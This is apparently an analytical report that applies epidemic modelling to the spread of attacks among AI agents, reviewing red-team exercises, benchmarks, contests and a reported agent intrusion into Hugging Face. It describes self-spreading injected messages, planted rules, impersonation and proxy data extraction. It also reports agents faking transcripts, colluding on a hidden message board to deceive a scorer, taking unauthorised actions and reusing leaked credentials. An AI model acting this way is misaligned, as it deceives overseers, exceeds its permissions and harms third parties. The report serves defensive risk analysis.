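Wu and colleagues explain why a success rate can't be converted into R without observing a running system. In their simplest case, R is the number of agents that receive unsafe work from an infected agent during its infection, multiplied by the chance that a recipient continues that work. They tested something close to the second factor by giving agents half-finished harmful tasks that appeared to come from earlier work. Across four model set-ups, the agents carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. Even a 95% chance gives an R below 1 if an infected agent hands work to only one other, while a 40% chance gives an R of 1.2 if it hands work to three.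 Wu and colleagues write that measuring contact and recovery rates requires experiments on instrumented clusters of agents.

### Counting infections in a simulated office

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closer to such an experiment. Its agents are personal assistants that run on real language models and cannot message one another. An attack spreads when an assistant reads an infected file, stores the attacker's goal in its memory, and later copies that goal into a new file that someone else's assistant reads. In the main version, the assistant also sends each new file to an attacker-run service that restores a clean copy of the attack.

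The experimenters built three worlds of 30 people, gave each person an assistant, and scheduled about 190 tasks over 60 time steps. They placed three infected files in each world and ran each of four models once per world. They then traced most of the infections to their probable sources and counted them.

| Model | R for agents infected by step 15 | R for steps 16–30 | Dispersion k | Median time between infections |
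|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | above 1,000 | 9 steps |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 10 steps |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 | 10 steps |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 10 steps |

The last column gives the time between an agent's infection and the infections that agent causes. This time mainly reflects how often each assistant's turn came up in the schedule.

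High early values of R must be followed by low ones, so the later values aren't evidence that assistants became more resistant. In any outbreak, each infection has at most one source, and the first infections didn't come from an infected agent, so R averaged over every agent infected by the end must be below 1. Agents infected late also had less time to infect others before the run ended.

The dispersion parameter, k, describes how unevenly agents spread the attack, and a small k means a few agents cause most infections. Over all 12 runs, 53% of infected agents infected nobody, while the most active fifth caused 69% of transmissions. The Kimi-K2.6 figure of 2.12 depends heavily on one agent that infected 19 others. The remaining 24 early cases average about 1.4. The experimenters call the estimates indicative because each early value rests on only 19 to 30 agents and they inferred the source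 of each infection from timing.

The tally also shows what limited the spread, which was an assumption in the AgentWorm projection. In the study's smaller test worlds, an assistant that read an infected file adopted the goal with a probability of 0.69 to 1.00, depending on the model. But when a clean assistant read a file, the file was infected only 18% to 55% of the time. In the large worlds, infections grew roughly linearly, by about one agent every two steps, rather than exponentially.

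In the standard model, an infection ends when someone cleans the agent. In this attack, resetting an assistant's memory would leave the infected file in circulation, where it could infect the assistant again. In one run, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 steps. A model of this attack therefore needs to track files as well as agents.

### Why the two sets of numbers do not match up

The AgentWorm range of 2.0 to 4.2 and the *Share-Borne AI Virus* range of 1.3 to 2.1 measure different things, so their closeness doesn't mean they support each other. The AgentWorm range is infections per cycle, calculated from an assumed number of contacts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* counts the infections each agent caused before its run ended. Over an agent's lifetime, the AgentWorm figure is 21 to 32, at least ten times higher than that count. The low count doesn't refute the projection either, because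 a world of 30 agents with three infected files could never produce an average that high.

The two studies also count different events. An AgentWorm infection requires an agent to store the attack, carry out its command and pass it on, while the other study only requires an agent to save the attacker's goal. The attacks also travel by different routes and mostly through different models.

The R values in *Share-Borne AI Virus* were also measured only after finding an attack that worked. For each model, the experimenters searched for a version that reliably reached a second assistant, then kept it. This took 109 development runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, so it has no R value. An R above 1 is not very surprising after such a search. It describes what a persistent attacker could achieve, but to project ordinary incidents,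 a firm would also need to know how often such attackers turn up. The attack is also weaker without the outside service. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the version without it reached a second assistant in 30% of runs.

### A controlled test of the number of links

The five contacts per cycle matter as much to the projection as the success rate does. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) studied the effect of the number of contacts in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. Agents that compare answers with more neighbours make fewer mistakes, but more links also give a false claim more ways to spread. In their worked example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. If agents adopt false claims too readily, no network can meet that 90% target and keep R below 1.

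They then ran six copies of grok-4.3 on 36 invented questions. One agent started with a false answer and passed it to its neighbours. Each neighbour also had a private source with the correct answer, and the prompt stated how reliable each source was. On average, the first agent misled 0.667 others with two links per agent, 1.333 with four and 1.667 with five.

The design of this experiment fixed the measured value of R. The false report always had a stated reliability of 0.80, and the six private sources ranged from 0.74 to 0.90. An agent that trusts the more reliable source will accept the false answer when its own source is rated 0.74 or 0.78, which is two cases in six. The model followed that rule in all 420 decisions, so the average had to be one third of the number of links. Niu and colleagues call the experiment a controlled instruction-following test, not an estimate of how errors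 spread spontaneously.

The experiment exposes a weakness of R in small groups. When every agent had five links, R was 1.667, so the false answer should have spread to more agents with each generation. But in the 12 questions that the experimenters followed to the end, it misled a third of the other agents and stopped after one generation. The experimenters asked each agent only once, when the claim first reached it. With five links, the first agent reached all the others at once, so there were no more agents to mislead.

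Adding links between agents raises R if each link carries a fixed amount of traffic, because total exposure grows. But if each agent divides a fixed amount of traffic among its links, Niu and colleagues prove that R stays the same when agents are equally susceptible. A projection that raises the number of contacts from five to ten therefore needs evidence that agents with more contacts send more messages.

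### How outbreaks die out by chance

Suppose a simulation projects R = 2, and a red team tests this by infecting one agent in a live system. If the attack reaches no other agents, or spreads to two and then stops, the projection was not necessarily wrong.

But R is only an average. Let q be the probability that an outbreak from one infected agent eventually dies out. If that agent infects three others, all three lines have to die out, which has probability q³ if they are independent. Averaging over the possible numbers of infections gives an equation for q. If those numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent chance events, the equation is

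q = e^(−R(1 − q))

and for R = 2 the solution is 0.20. So the outbreak fails 20% of the time even though the projection is right.

Uneven spreading makes failure much more likely. The standard model for it is the negative binomial distribution, which has the dispersion parameter k and gives

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

For R = 2 and k = 0.1, the probability that an outbreak dies out is 0.89. Each infected agent still infects two others on average, but 74% infect none, compared with 14% in the Poisson case, and a small number infect very many. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a range of k for SARS and COVID-19, with 0.1 at the low end. The lowest k it measured among agents was 0.37, at which an outbreak with R = 2 would die out 70% of the time.

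Niu and colleagues simulated groups of 32 agents and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents spread the false claim. Only 19.6% of runs became outbreaks at R = 1.2, compared with 58.4% at R = 2.4.

Outbreaks in *Share-Borne AI Virus* died out less often than this theory suggests. With the paper's pooled values, R = 1.66 and k = 0.79, an outbreak from one infected agent would die out about 64% of the time, and one from three about 26%. Roughly three of the 12 runs should have died out, but the attack reached at least 60% of agents in every run. The comparison is rough because the value of k includes agents infected late. The outbreaks probably persisted because the experimenters designed the sharing schedule so that they would neither die out nor trivially spread to everyone. That was sensible for studying transmission, but it makes the runs weak evidence of how often an attack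 would take hold in an ordinary office.

A single failed attack gives a red team only weak evidence that R is below 1. An attack with R below 1 always dies out eventually, but one with R = 2 and k = 0.1 also dies out 89% of the time, so one failure raises the odds that R is below 1, rather than 2, by a factor of only 1.1. Under the Poisson assumption, the factor would be about 5. Five failures in a row would practically rule out R = 2 in the Poisson case, but with k = 0.1 they would still happen 56% of the time. The number of runs a test needs therefore depends on how unevenly agents spread the attack.

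## What has red teaming of live multi-agent systems found?

The best-known attacks on live multi-agent systems come from exploratory exercises, in which testers tried whatever seemed likely to work. These exercises show how an attack can travel between agents, but they don't give failure rates because nobody counted every attempt. Tests with a fixed number of runs have measured failure rates, but only for narrower systems and under unusual conditions.

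### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a February 2026 exercise with six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had an email account, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access to its own virtual machine. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server, and two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. The team published eleven main case studies, most of which describe agents failing, and five more in which attacks failed or the agents behaved better than expected.

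In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to help write a set of rules for its chat server. Ash stored a link to the rules in its memory, but the researcher could still edit them and later added harmful instructions. Ash then removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link, unprompted, to a second agent, Jarvis. Shapira and colleagues say that this extended the researcher's control to Jarvis. However, their account doesn't describe Jarvis acting on the planted rules, so in a model of contagion the case would count as contact between agents but not as an infection.

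Ash refused to follow the planted rules about half the time. The researcher reworded them after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied every time. So the attack's success rate was about 50% per attempt, but 100% when the researcher kept trying.

Another researcher told Ash and an agent named Flux to keep replying to each other. They did so for about an hour, then stopped on their own. In a shorter exchange, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code publicly to compare the two. This confusion arose because Flux was reading a shared channel, so a test of Flux alone would not have produced it.

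The team designed these tests after a false alarm. They thought two agents were stuck in an endless loop, and the owner took Flux down. They then learned that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. To count spontaneous failures, a red team needs logs that show who started each exchange.

After the two weeks ended, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and had Ash send a false accusation to all its email contacts. Several recipients asked about the message within minutes. A label on the published logs puts the number of agents contacted at more than 52, but the account doesn't include how many passed the accusation on. The attacker determined the number of contacts by asking for as many as possible, so a model that fixes this number in advance, as the AgentWorm projection does, could set it far too low.

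A different impostor emailed the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, claiming that someone had stolen their owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the owner's chat account, one of the supposedly stolen accounts, and then took each other's agreement as confirmation. If each agent wrongly accepts 10% of such claims and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If both rely on the same flawed check, both will be wrong 10% of the time, and a model that multiplies their error rates would wrongly treat the second agent as an additional safeguard.

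Doug also warned Mira about a researcher's request to move a file, which Doug had refused but Mira had carried out. Doug told Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira announced that it would refuse in future. The team found no lasting record of this in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have retained the lesson after the conversation ended.

In another failed attack, a researcher couldn't get an agent to broadcast a malicious message to other agents. The agent also refused more than 14 variations of an attempt to fake special privileges. Even with a true success rate of 19%, 14 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, and these attempts weren't independent because one person tried similar ideas on one agent.

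Shapira and colleagues write that their goal was not "to statistically estimate failure rates", and they didn't document every failed attempt. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded by opening a new private channel, where the agent had no record of its earlier suspicions. Without the number of failures, nobody can calculate the attack's success rate. The team also ignored OpenClaw's security advice that its agents are not meant for use by several people, so the cases apply most directly to firms that ignore it too.

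### An internal platform with more than 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a much larger system, an internal platform where more than 100 agents each represented a person. The agents ran on several generations of OpenAI's GPT models, and a timer activated each one every few minutes. They posted in a public forum, exchanged private messages, traded goods and voted on each other's posts. By the time of the tests, they had weeks of conversation history. The platform had some protections, including a 30-minute wait between posts and limits on tool use.

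#### The self-spreading message

The red team sent one agent a message that told it to disclose private data and forward the same instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. This used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for.

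This is good evidence that such a message can keep passing from agent to agent without further help from the attacker, but weaker evidence about the chance of infection per contact. Even a chance of 0.74 per hop, the lowest in the AgentWorm relay chains, would produce six successes in a row 16% of the time. Like those chains, the test can't show whether an outbreak would grow, because each agent passed the message to only one other.

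The agents chose the next recipient themselves, and the message reached all six before it came back. If each had picked at random from the other five, this would have happened only about 4% of the time, so the agents may have avoided those that already had the message. A standard epidemic model assumes random contacts, so more of its contacts would go to agents that are already infected.

#### The false accusation

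In another test, the attacker manipulated an agent with a good reputation into posting a false claim about another agent, then nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some of those agents invented evidence, and others downvoted an agent that objected. No one, including the accusing agent's owner, could have traced the campaign to the attacker from the posts.

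The accusing agent wrote 108 of the 299 comments, and the other 41 agents wrote fewer than five each on average, so the accusation caught on less widely than the total suggests. Microsoft Research doesn't say how many of these agents the attacker had nudged, or how many comments an ordinary post receives. A modeller would need both numbers to turn the result into an amplification factor like the one Karim and colleagues set by judgment.

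#### Manufactured agreement and the proxy chain

The attacker created three accounts with official-sounding names to exploit agents that check before they act. All three contacted each targeted agent about an invented audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One listed five of its private correspondents and summarised the conversations, and another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. Some refused, and one of these replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research gives no numbers for either group, so the test shows that false confirmation can work but not what share of agents it works on.

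The proxy chain needed only one message from the attacker, who told an agent to act as a helper for a second agent and report back. The helper wrote its own friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, the second agent revealed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. The helper passed all of this on to the attacker, who never had any contact with the second agent.

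A contagion model would fail to capture most of the harm in this case. Neither agent tried to recruit others, so R would be close to zero even though the attack succeeded. Testers could also easily miss the attack in a live test, because each agent's log contains only an ordinary conversation. They have to follow information across the whole platform to count such attacks.

#### Resistance that spread between agents

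A few agents became more cautious without specific instructions. One often posted warnings about suspicious content. Another responded to a discussion of the attacks by writing a manifesto on privacy, which became one of the platform's top posts. Other agents later used the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Some of these agents were new and had not yet encountered those attacks.

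This contradicts the simplest epidemic model's assumption that agents stay equally susceptible. It also makes a success rate hard to measure on a live platform, because the red team's early attacks started the discussion that made its later ones less effective. If an attack succeeds in eight of its first ten trials and two of the next ten, the 50% average doesn't describe the platform before or after the testing. Microsoft Research doesn't report success rates before and after the manifesto, so the size of the effect is unknown.

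### What one success proves

A single successful attack refutes a claim that it can't happen and shows which mechanisms a model needs. For example, the containment model could not represent the proxy chain because it follows one agent at a time. Catalogues of failures can also help identify these mechanisms. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) defines 20 ways in which agents with private information fail to work together, some of which need no attacker. In one, an agent never contacts another agent that holds material it needs.

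One success in five attempts suggests a rate of about 20%, and one in 500 suggests 0.2%, so a report that gives only the success doesn't show how often the failure happens. If a team reports at least one success in 100 independent attempts, that result would occur 99.4% of the time at a true rate of 5% and almost always at 50%, so it can't distinguish between those rates. It is evidence against very low rates, since a rate of 0.1% would produce a success in only 9.5% of such exercises.

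Exploratory red teaming would be more useful to risk modellers if it reported even a rough count of attempts. That count still wouldn't show how often incidents happen in normal use, because red teams choose their targets and change their methods when something fails. Microsoft Research suggests using controlled benchmarks to quantify the risks it found.

### Attacks with two agents already compromised

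*MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a benchmark. It includes teams of agents for finance, software engineering and customer relations, with tools that work inside a sandbox. In each team, a main agent splits up the work, coordinators distribute it, and specialists carry it out or check it. Every attack has a forbidden action as its goal, such as resetting a customer's password for an attacker, and succeeds if the team carries out that action.

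The attacker may compromise two agents, but not the one that performs the forbidden action. Xu and colleagues choose the two using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a group's result. Suppose an attack always fails when no agent is compromised, succeeds 10% of the time when either A or B alone is compromised, and succeeds 70% of the time when both are. Compromising A adds 10 percentage points if A comes first and 60 if B is already compromised. A's Shapley value is the average of these, 35 points. The interaction between A and B is 50 points, which is the 70 points they add together minus the 10 that each adds alone.

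An attacking model then writes instructions for both compromised agents, studies why each attempt failed, and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. The experiments used 20 tasks per workflow. The table shows averages over the published risk categories.

| Model running the team | Finance | Software engineering | Customer relations | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 89% | 17% | 55.6% |
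| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 87% | 20% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 75% | 29% | 61.8% |

The overall rates give each risk category equal weight, so they don't apply to a firm whose agents do mostly one kind of work. The low rates in customer relations may partly reflect poor performance, since the same teams often failed at legitimate work in that field. Teams running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed none of the ordinary tasks that involved deals. A better model might help an attacker as well as the firm. The samples are also small. If half the attacks succeed in a workflow of 20 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 70%.

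The choice of attack made an even larger difference. Xu and colleagues ran four older methods on the same teams, again with two compromised agents. The best of them succeeded in 1.0% of cases against Claude Opus 4.7, 2.8% against GPT-5.5 and 19.4% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A firm that had tested its Claude agents with only those methods might have put 1% into its risk model when 62% was achievable. The new attack may be capable of more against GPT-5.5 and Gemini than the results show, because the attacking model refined its instructions against Claude and then reused them on the other two.

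A projection can use these rates as its last factor, the chance of a harmful action once two well-chosen agents are compromised. The firm still needs to estimate the chance that both are compromised. If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each agent, and the two events are independent, the attack succeeds 0.15% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7. If one weakness exposes both agents together, the attack succeeds 3.1% of the time. The experiments start with the agents already compromised, so they don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

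Xu and colleagues also found that a few agents accounted for most of the attack's success and that these agents differed from task to task. A projection that gives every agent the same weight would spread the risk too evenly.

### 122 runs with live internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, accidentally measured how often agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, across two simulated networks and seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Agents took such unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting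 it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

Ten of 122 runs is 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 14%. AISI also reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so the runs can be separated by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share | 95% interval |
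|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 14% |

The 8% is an average over the mix of models AISI happened to test, and it would have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5.

Each run involved one agent working on its own task, but this unintentionally became a multi-agent test. An agent left public messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. It also left accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used.

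This matters for the intervals in the table, which assume the runs were independent. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity. If the dependent runs gave only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval for all seven models would widen to about 4% to 18%. It would also be wrong to treat the 21% as a fixed property of Mythos 5, since some runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier run left something behind.

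These are not attack success rates, because no attacker was involved. The agents had a difficult hacking task, open internet access and no external filters. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the instructions, which made the task seem impossible within the rules, but agents acted without authorisation in some correctly configured runs too. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. A firm modelling agents with similar freedom could use the rates as a rough starting value for the chance that an agent exceeds its task, but not for the chance that it gets out of a closed network, because this network was open.

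### Public competitions

Competitions provide far more attempts than laboratory exercises, but they mostly test agents one at a time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. According to Gray Swan (2025), which ran the contest, it lasted from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and covered 44 harmful behaviours. Participants succeeded about 62,000 times, or in 3.4% of attempts.

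That low rate gave the models little protection, because participants eventually got every model to show every target behaviour. If each attempt independently had a 3.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 97% chance in 100 attempts.

In a later contest, participants attacked agents by hiding instructions in the emails, files and web pages the agents read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 8,648 successful attacks by 464 participants against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

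These are rates per attempt, and rates per submission can be much higher. In the contest, participants could try an attack, look at the response, and submit it for judging only if it seemed promising. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, so the same 8,648 successes amount to 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, not as real-world frequencies, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But vulnerability could exceed this bound. A harmful action usually didn't count if the agent openly mentioned it to its user. The attackers also varied widely in skill, and a more skilled group could have achieved a higher rate under the same rules.

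Such rates could be much lower than the chance of transmission needed for an epidemic model, because a self-spreading attack reuses a version that has already worked instead of making a fresh attempt of average quality at each contact. The AgentWorm projection assumes five contacts per cycle and 5% clean-up. Under those assumptions, a 0.5% chance of transmission would give a lifetime R of 0.5 and the attack would die out, while 8.5% would give an R of 8.5 and it would spread widely. The contest data would be more useful if analysts followed individual attacks from one target to the next. Dziemian and colleagues have begun to do this and found strategies that carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several families of models. However, the targets were separate agents, and none had to pass the attack on.

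## Why do static estimates miss what interacting agents do?

A static estimate, whose parameters stay fixed while agents interact, can be wrong for three reasons: the analyst may have chosen the wrong parameters, the model may have a structural error that no parameters can fix, or the numbers may come from tests in a setting unlike the deployed one. These errors need different remedies, and mistaking one for another can make the projection worse.

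METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found at least one faked tool-call record in about 7% of transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion (96 of about 1,300), as reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ozer and colleagues mistakenly give this figure as the success rate of agents that tried to fake their records. By METR's stricter count, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. If the true share was 20%, about 37% of the interested agents succeeded at least once. If it was about 50%, as looser estimates suggest, about 15% did. A modeller who used 7% as the chance that concealment works could therefore set it two to five times too low.

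Correcting a structural error requires changing the model itself. An analyst could raise the containment model's escape probability until the total matched an observed rate, but the model would still show no benefit from blocking messages between agents, because it has no term for them.

The third error is to apply rates measured in an evaluation to agents in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion, the agents ran with safeguards switched off because the evaluation was meant to measure the most they could do. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions of its commercial products. The result favours OpenAI's own products, but if it holds, a customer who used the rate from the evaluation would greatly overestimate the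 risk. If agents behave better when they detect a test, as Nagaraj and Lee warn, the rate from an evaluation would instead be too low.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

On 7 July, OpenAI began a new round of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

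The agents could install software through an internal package server, which didn't keep its users' activity separate. Agents in training had been leaving notes for one another there since May. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call team decided not to stop it. A week later, agent traffic crashed the server. OpenAI then replaced the server, closed the routes OpenAI had found, and resumed its cyber evaluations.

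By the evening of 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages. One agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help, and 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they inferred from the benchmark's published paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. This search led to the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because agents hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked.

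On 10 July, an agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent made a Hugging Face server leak private data. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, agents went from controlling a single process to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. About 700 agents took part.

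Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with public models. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, adds the only customer content involved was five datasets, apparently connected with the benchmark. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's postmortem as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the intrusion until 20 July.

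### What independent runs would have produced

The containment model projects a 0.301% risk per run with layered controls. Over 1,200 independent runs, that implies 3.6 incidents on average and a 97% chance of at least one. The chance of more than 12 incidents is about one in 10,000. Even the 2.498% risk with weak controls implies only about 30 incidents, not 700 agents in one campaign.

However, 1,200 is the number of agents that used the board, not the number of runs. If there were 28,000 runs, which would fit "tens of thousands", the weak-controls figure would imply 700 incidents, exactly the reported number of participants. The match would mean very little, because the projection would still describe the wrong kind of event. Independent incidents would be scattered across the whole evaluation, while most of these agents joined within hours of one discovery.

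Clustering also changes the chance of having any incident. Suppose the average stays at 3.6 attacking agents per 1,200, but agents attack only in campaigns of 700. A campaign then occurs in about 0.5% of 1,200-agent evaluations (3.6 divided by 700), whereas if agents acted independently, the chance of at least one incident would be 97%. So an estimate that assumes independence can greatly overstate the chance of an incident and understate its size. A firm also has to decide whether to count attacking agents or intrusions, since Hugging Face experienced one intrusion, not 700.

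The intrusion can't validate the five-stage model, because Ozer and colleagues built the model afterward and took its stages from public accounts of the intrusion. A good fit would show only that the model describes those accounts well.

### Shared causes

Suppose an attack has to pass five stages and has a 50% chance at each. If the stages are independent, it succeeds 3.1% of the time. Now suppose that a misconfiguration is present 10% of the time and raises the chance at every stage to 90%. For each stage to keep its average of 50%, its chance during the rest of the time must be 45.6%. The attack then succeeds with probability

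0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.456⁵ = 7.7%

This is about two and a half times the first figure, although the average at each stage has not changed. About three quarters of the successful attacks happen while the misconfiguration is present. A red team that tested only a correctly configured copy would measure 45.6% at every stage and project 2.0%, which would make the error larger.

The clearest shared cause in the intrusion was the set of tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. In the containment model, raising task difficulty from its lowest value to its highest only triples the odds of reward hacking. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because discussing a task isn't the same as reward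 hacking, but the gap suggests that the model understates the effect of difficulty.

To represent shared causes, a simulation should first sample the conditions many agents have in common, such as an impossible task or a shared credential. It can then sample each agent's behaviour given those conditions.

A shared cause lowers the risk if it helps an attack at one stage and hurts it at another. Suppose half of all agents are noisy, with a 90% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of evading detection, and the other half are quiet, with the chances reversed. The average chance of success at each stage is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%, but every agent's true chance of doing both is 9%. Similarly, in early July, the same heavy traffic that let agents share their findings also crashed the server and triggered an investigation.

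### Adaptation by agents and attackers

A static estimate holds a control's effect constant over time, so it misses how agents and attackers adapt. OpenAI blocked the known routes through its package server on 5 and 6 July, and agents had a new message board two days later. The researcher who attacked Ash in *Agents of Chaos* adapted in a similar way.

Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way round a control. On average, one agent gets through, and there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If the agents can't communicate, the damage is limited to what one or two can do, but if the first to succeed tells the others, hundreds may use the same method. A model therefore needs one probability that an agent finds the method and another that other agents adopt it.

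Communication can also make agents more capable than any of them would be alone. METR concludes that the agents on the board reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. For example, some arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after their own runs had ended, which an agent working alone could never have used. The containment model draws a capability score for each agent separately, so it can't represent an advantage that depends on the group.

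Defenders adapt as well. Hugging Face revoked the agents' credentials on 13 July. A risk model that holds the agents' chance of keeping access fixed would overstate how long an attack lasts.

### Messages that change at each hop

Epidemic models usually treat an attack as a fixed object that agents copy. On the board, agents summarised and added to one another's messages, and errors could become accepted as fact as they were passed on. The claim that a scorer would check transcripts began as an inference from a paper. When the agent that had started the board passed its notes to a successor, it called the scorer strict without saying that this was a guess. The successor then sent hundreds of assignments, most of them to work on ways past the supposed check.

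The mistake lasted partly because agents couldn't easily test it. Scoring began only after an agent submitted its answer, and submitting normally ended the run. Another agent falsely claimed that agents' computing environments crashed on a regular schedule, and it predicted the next wave of crashes. When that prediction failed, other agents quickly rejected the claim.

So a model should track the content of a message as well as its spread. At each hop, the recipient may pass it on unchanged, drop the harmful part, correct it or make it more dangerous. If agents pass a message on 90% of the time and keep its harmful instruction in 80% of those cases, the message survives five hops 59% of the time, but the instruction only 19%. A model with a constant infection rate would overstate the harm threefold. In July, the harm grew instead, as other agents developed the exposed credentials into much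 deeper access.

### Accumulated memory

On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different model, found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used both to regain administrator access. These agents started with part of the work already done, but most simulations would treat their evaluation as a new, independent run.

In the five-stage example, an attack with a 50% chance at each stage succeeds 3.1% of the time. If an earlier run left behind a working route and valid credentials that guarantee success at two of the stages, the next attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. A simulation therefore has to carry files, credentials and agents' notes over from one run to the next, unless the firm wipes them between runs.

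Wiping the files may not be enough to stop unauthorised communication. Replacing the package server erased the old messages, but OpenAI notes that it had trained the agents behind the new board while the earlier board existed. In its review of one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind rose sharply. A modeller who tracked only the overall rate would have missed that rise.

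### Norms that change success rates

An agent's willingness to join an attack may depend on what other agents are doing. For example, it might join 5% of the time when no others have, but 90% of the time once most have. A red team that tests the agent alone would measure 5%. Neither figure would be right throughout an attack, so a projection has to vary the chance of joining with the share of agents that have already joined.

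The jump in participation from 20% to over 90% looks like this kind of effect, but the evidence is ambiguous because the attack became much more promising at the same time. METR used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers, with some agents in several groups. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The classification suggests that the prospect of useful information mattered more than loyalty to the group, but it can't show how many agents would have joined if the others had stayed out.

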